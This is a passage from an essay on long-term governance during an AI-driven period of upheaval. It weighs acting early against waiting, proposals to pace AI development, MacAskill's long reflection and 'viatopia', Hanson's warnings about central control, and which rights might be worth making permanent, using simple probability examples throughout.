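| Chance that an upheaval ruins a good order | Starting from a bad order | Starting from a good order |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88% | 100% |
| 5% | 64% | 68% |
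| 10% | 49% | 51% |
| 20% | 33% | 33% |

If upheavals can do damage as well as correct mistakes, the starting point hardly matters after 20 of them. The result depends on whether upheavals correct mistakes more often than they do damage. If the two are equally likely, more openness to upheaval leaves the result to chance, and whatever order is in place when disruptive invention ends may last.

People try to improve things, which should make repair somewhat more likely than it would be by chance. But upheavals favour whoever is best organized or most ruthless. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, drawing on work by Nick Beckstead, suspect the values people adopted after a global catastrophe would be worse than today's. They think social progress has recently been unusually good by historical standards, and since nobody quite understands why, nobody can be confident it would resume after an interruption.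 They acknowledge that others dispute this. If Brauner and Grosse-Holz are right, people in fairly free countries have more to lose from the next 20 upheavals than people living under tyrants.

### Acting while influence lasts

MacAskill argues for acting before the window closes. He estimates that the expected variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. Variance measures how spread out the possible outcomes are. If the future's value depended equally on three independent coin tosses, tossing one coin this century would remove a third of the variance.

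This is a large share for one century, but most of the uncertainty would remain. The standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the average, would fall by only 18%. MacAskill offers the figure as a personal view, without deriving it from a model. The figure is more consistent with many important things being settled soon while many others stay open than with everything becoming fixed at once.

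*Beyond Existential Risk* divides early action into delaying lock-in and improving it. To delay it, governments could negotiate limits on the computing power used for AI, temporarily ban claims to resources in space, or write treaties that expire unless the parties renew them. To improve it, they could spread power over AI among several countries and keep ideologues and would-be dictators away from the design of lasting institutions.

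People who act early know less, which is a reason to wait. Suppose an action today has a 60% chance of pushing the future in the right direction and a 40% chance of pushing it equally far in the wrong one. Its expected benefit is 20% of what it would be if the action were certain to be right. If later people would have a 90% chance of being right but only a fifth as much influence, their expected benefit would be 16% on the same scale, so acting now is slightly better. If we have only a 55% chance of being right, our expected benefit falls to 10%, and waiting is better.

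This favours early actions that will probably look good whatever people later believe. An expiry date on a space treaty is one example, because later generations can renew the treaty if they like it. Writing today's favoured moral theory into an AI that enforces a constitution would be much riskier.

### Slowing AI

Another response is to lengthen the period. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI to improve more slowly so that work on preventing its risks could keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include a speed limit on AI that helps to build better AI. According to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait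 and delayed a training run by at least six weeks.

These proposals are about safety, but they would also give people more time to correct political mistakes. If each generation of AI takes six months, a 90-day wait would extend that to about nine months, and a decade of disruption would become 15 years. If a mistake has a 1% chance of being corrected each year, its chance of being corrected during the disruption would rise from 10% to 14%. A 14-day wait would add less than a year to the decade. The gain would be smaller if developers spent the waiting time on tests they would have run anyway, or if slow experiments, rather than AI, were limiting the pace of invention.

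A longer period of disruption also gives would-be rulers more time to make their power permanent. If the yearly risk that someone succeeds is 3%, extending the period from 10 to 15 years raises the total risk from 26% to 37%. Slower progress would have to cut the yearly risk to about 2% to keep the total at 26%. It might, because a lead of a few months gives a country less of an advantage when technology changes slowly. Slowing AI is therefore most useful if it also reduces the advantage of being ahead.

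White House adviser David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", in which companies get governments to write rules that benefit them (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Two months earlier, he had said that Anthropic and OpenAI should slow down without asking for anything in return, and that product liability would discipline AI better than a system of government approval (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

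Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) comes from the opposite direction. It welcomes regulation but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially on terms set by the leading company.

The charge of regulatory capture has some merit whatever Amodei's motives are. If every developer waits the same number of days, the leaders keep their lead, and big companies can afford audits more easily than small ones. But a company that slows down alone may be overtaken by one that doesn't, so Sacks's alternative would probably lengthen the period very little.

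Amodei also rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts rather than argues that AI will turn out well if everybody does their job.

### A long reflection

A third response is to build an order stable enough to prevent disaster but still open to revision. In his 2022 book, MacAskill calls one version the long reflection, a secure and settled period in which people could spend centuries debating what a good society would be. They would take irreversible steps, such as settling other stars, only afterwards. Long delays would do no harm, because the order would be designed to last until people had finished thinking.

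Reflection gets harder once people have spread out, because messages between distant star systems take years or centuries. Settlers who left before the debate ended might never rejoin it. But keeping everyone at home until then would be difficult. If 1,000 groups could launch a settlement ship and each had a 0.1% chance of doing so in a given year, at least one would launch in 63% of years. Preventing launches during centuries of reflection would require enforcement that almost never failed.

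Finnveden and colleagues suggest people could approach such a state gradually. A group unsure of its values might begin by protecting only the conditions for a good debate, then make other features permanent over hundreds of years as it grew more confident. This process might look like a long reflection if all of humanity took part, but it could look much like lock-in escape velocity if a small group held power.

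MacAskill has more recently used "viatopia" to mean a good stopping place on the way to an unknown destination. He tells Wiblin that past utopias soon came to look like dystopias, and that people who only fix obvious problems one at a time may miss a threat to everything. His model is the American Constitutional Convention, which established a process for making decisions and left room for experiment.

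The convention is also a warning, because its delegates protected a grave wrong from the process meant to correct mistakes. They made the Constitution amendable but barred any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of enslaved people. Whoever sets up a long reflection will face the same temptation, and will have to set it up during the upheaval, before the reflecting has begun.

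### Whether central control is the greater danger

Robin Hanson warned on Overcoming Bias that a power able to limit competition could itself lock in the world's values. His warning also applies to a long reflection. MacAskill suggests in his book that international rules might stop any country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law stops a company from dominating a market. Someone would need enough power to enforce those rules against the world's largest countries.

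Hanson also doubts that expert deliberation has changed values much in the past, so he sees little reason to take this risk to allow more of it. He suspects that many people want to limit competition because they think they already know the best values and fear that those values would lose. He does not accuse MacAskill of this, and he shares MacAskill's wish for more experiments with policies and institutions.

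MacAskill agrees about part of the danger. He tells Wiblin that any single ruler would probably have the wrong moral views, and that people who rise to supreme power tend to be worse than average. Rulers also stop hearing from people who disagree with them. If governments are going to build superintelligent AI, he therefore prefers that a coalition of democracies build it rather than one country, though he admits that a coalition also risks concentrating power. If each of five members had an independent 20% chance of becoming authoritarian, the chance that all five did would be about 0.03%. The true risk would be higher, because the same technologies would tempt all five governments at once.

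Central control can be worth its drawbacks if the danger is large enough. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a hypothetical case in which terrorists have bioweapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but its authoritarian controls would make the future 5% less valuable forever. The expected value of the future would be 99% of a safe and free future's value without the government, and 95% with it. The government would be the better choice only if it removed more than five percentage points of risk.

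Hanson's warning applies most strongly to a central power with a broad mandate and its own AI-run army, and less to a narrow treaty among states that keep their own forces. Leaving everything to competition is also dangerous, because a winner could still emerge or competition could gradually spread values that nobody chose. Hanson expects this spread of values to be much slower, which is an advantage if correcting mistakes takes calendar time.

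### What might be worth making permanent

Nearly everyone would like some things to survive every future upheaval. Finnveden and colleagues give basic human rights as an example. People might also want a permanent ban on weapons that could end civilization, since a single violation could be enough to destroy it.

A right that is merely hard to abolish may not survive repeated upheavals. If each upheaval has a 10% chance of destroying it, the right has only a 12% chance of surviving 20 of them. Reducing the risk to 1% per upheaval raises that chance to 82%. Germany's 1949 constitution, written by people who remembered the collapse of the Weimar Republic, forbids any amendment that would remove its protection of human dignity or its democratic basis. A revolution or a new constitution could still remove these protections.

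People can define a good principle too narrowly. Most of the men who proclaimed equal rights in the eighteenth century did not extend them to women or to the people they enslaved. If someone today fixed a list of rights for human beings, and later generations concluded that some digital minds can suffer, an AI enforcing the original wording might have to ignore those minds. One safeguard would be to make it easy to extend a right to new holders and very hard to take it away from existing ones. This would not suit every right, because some rights conflict with others. A permanent right to own a star system, for example, would limit what everyone else could do with it.

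Rules that expire unless renewed suit such cases better. A government could allocate space resources for 50 years at a time and let the next generation decide whether to continue. But an expiry date helps only if somebody can refuse to renew. If the owners of the star systems also controlled the vote and the army, they would renew the rule every time.
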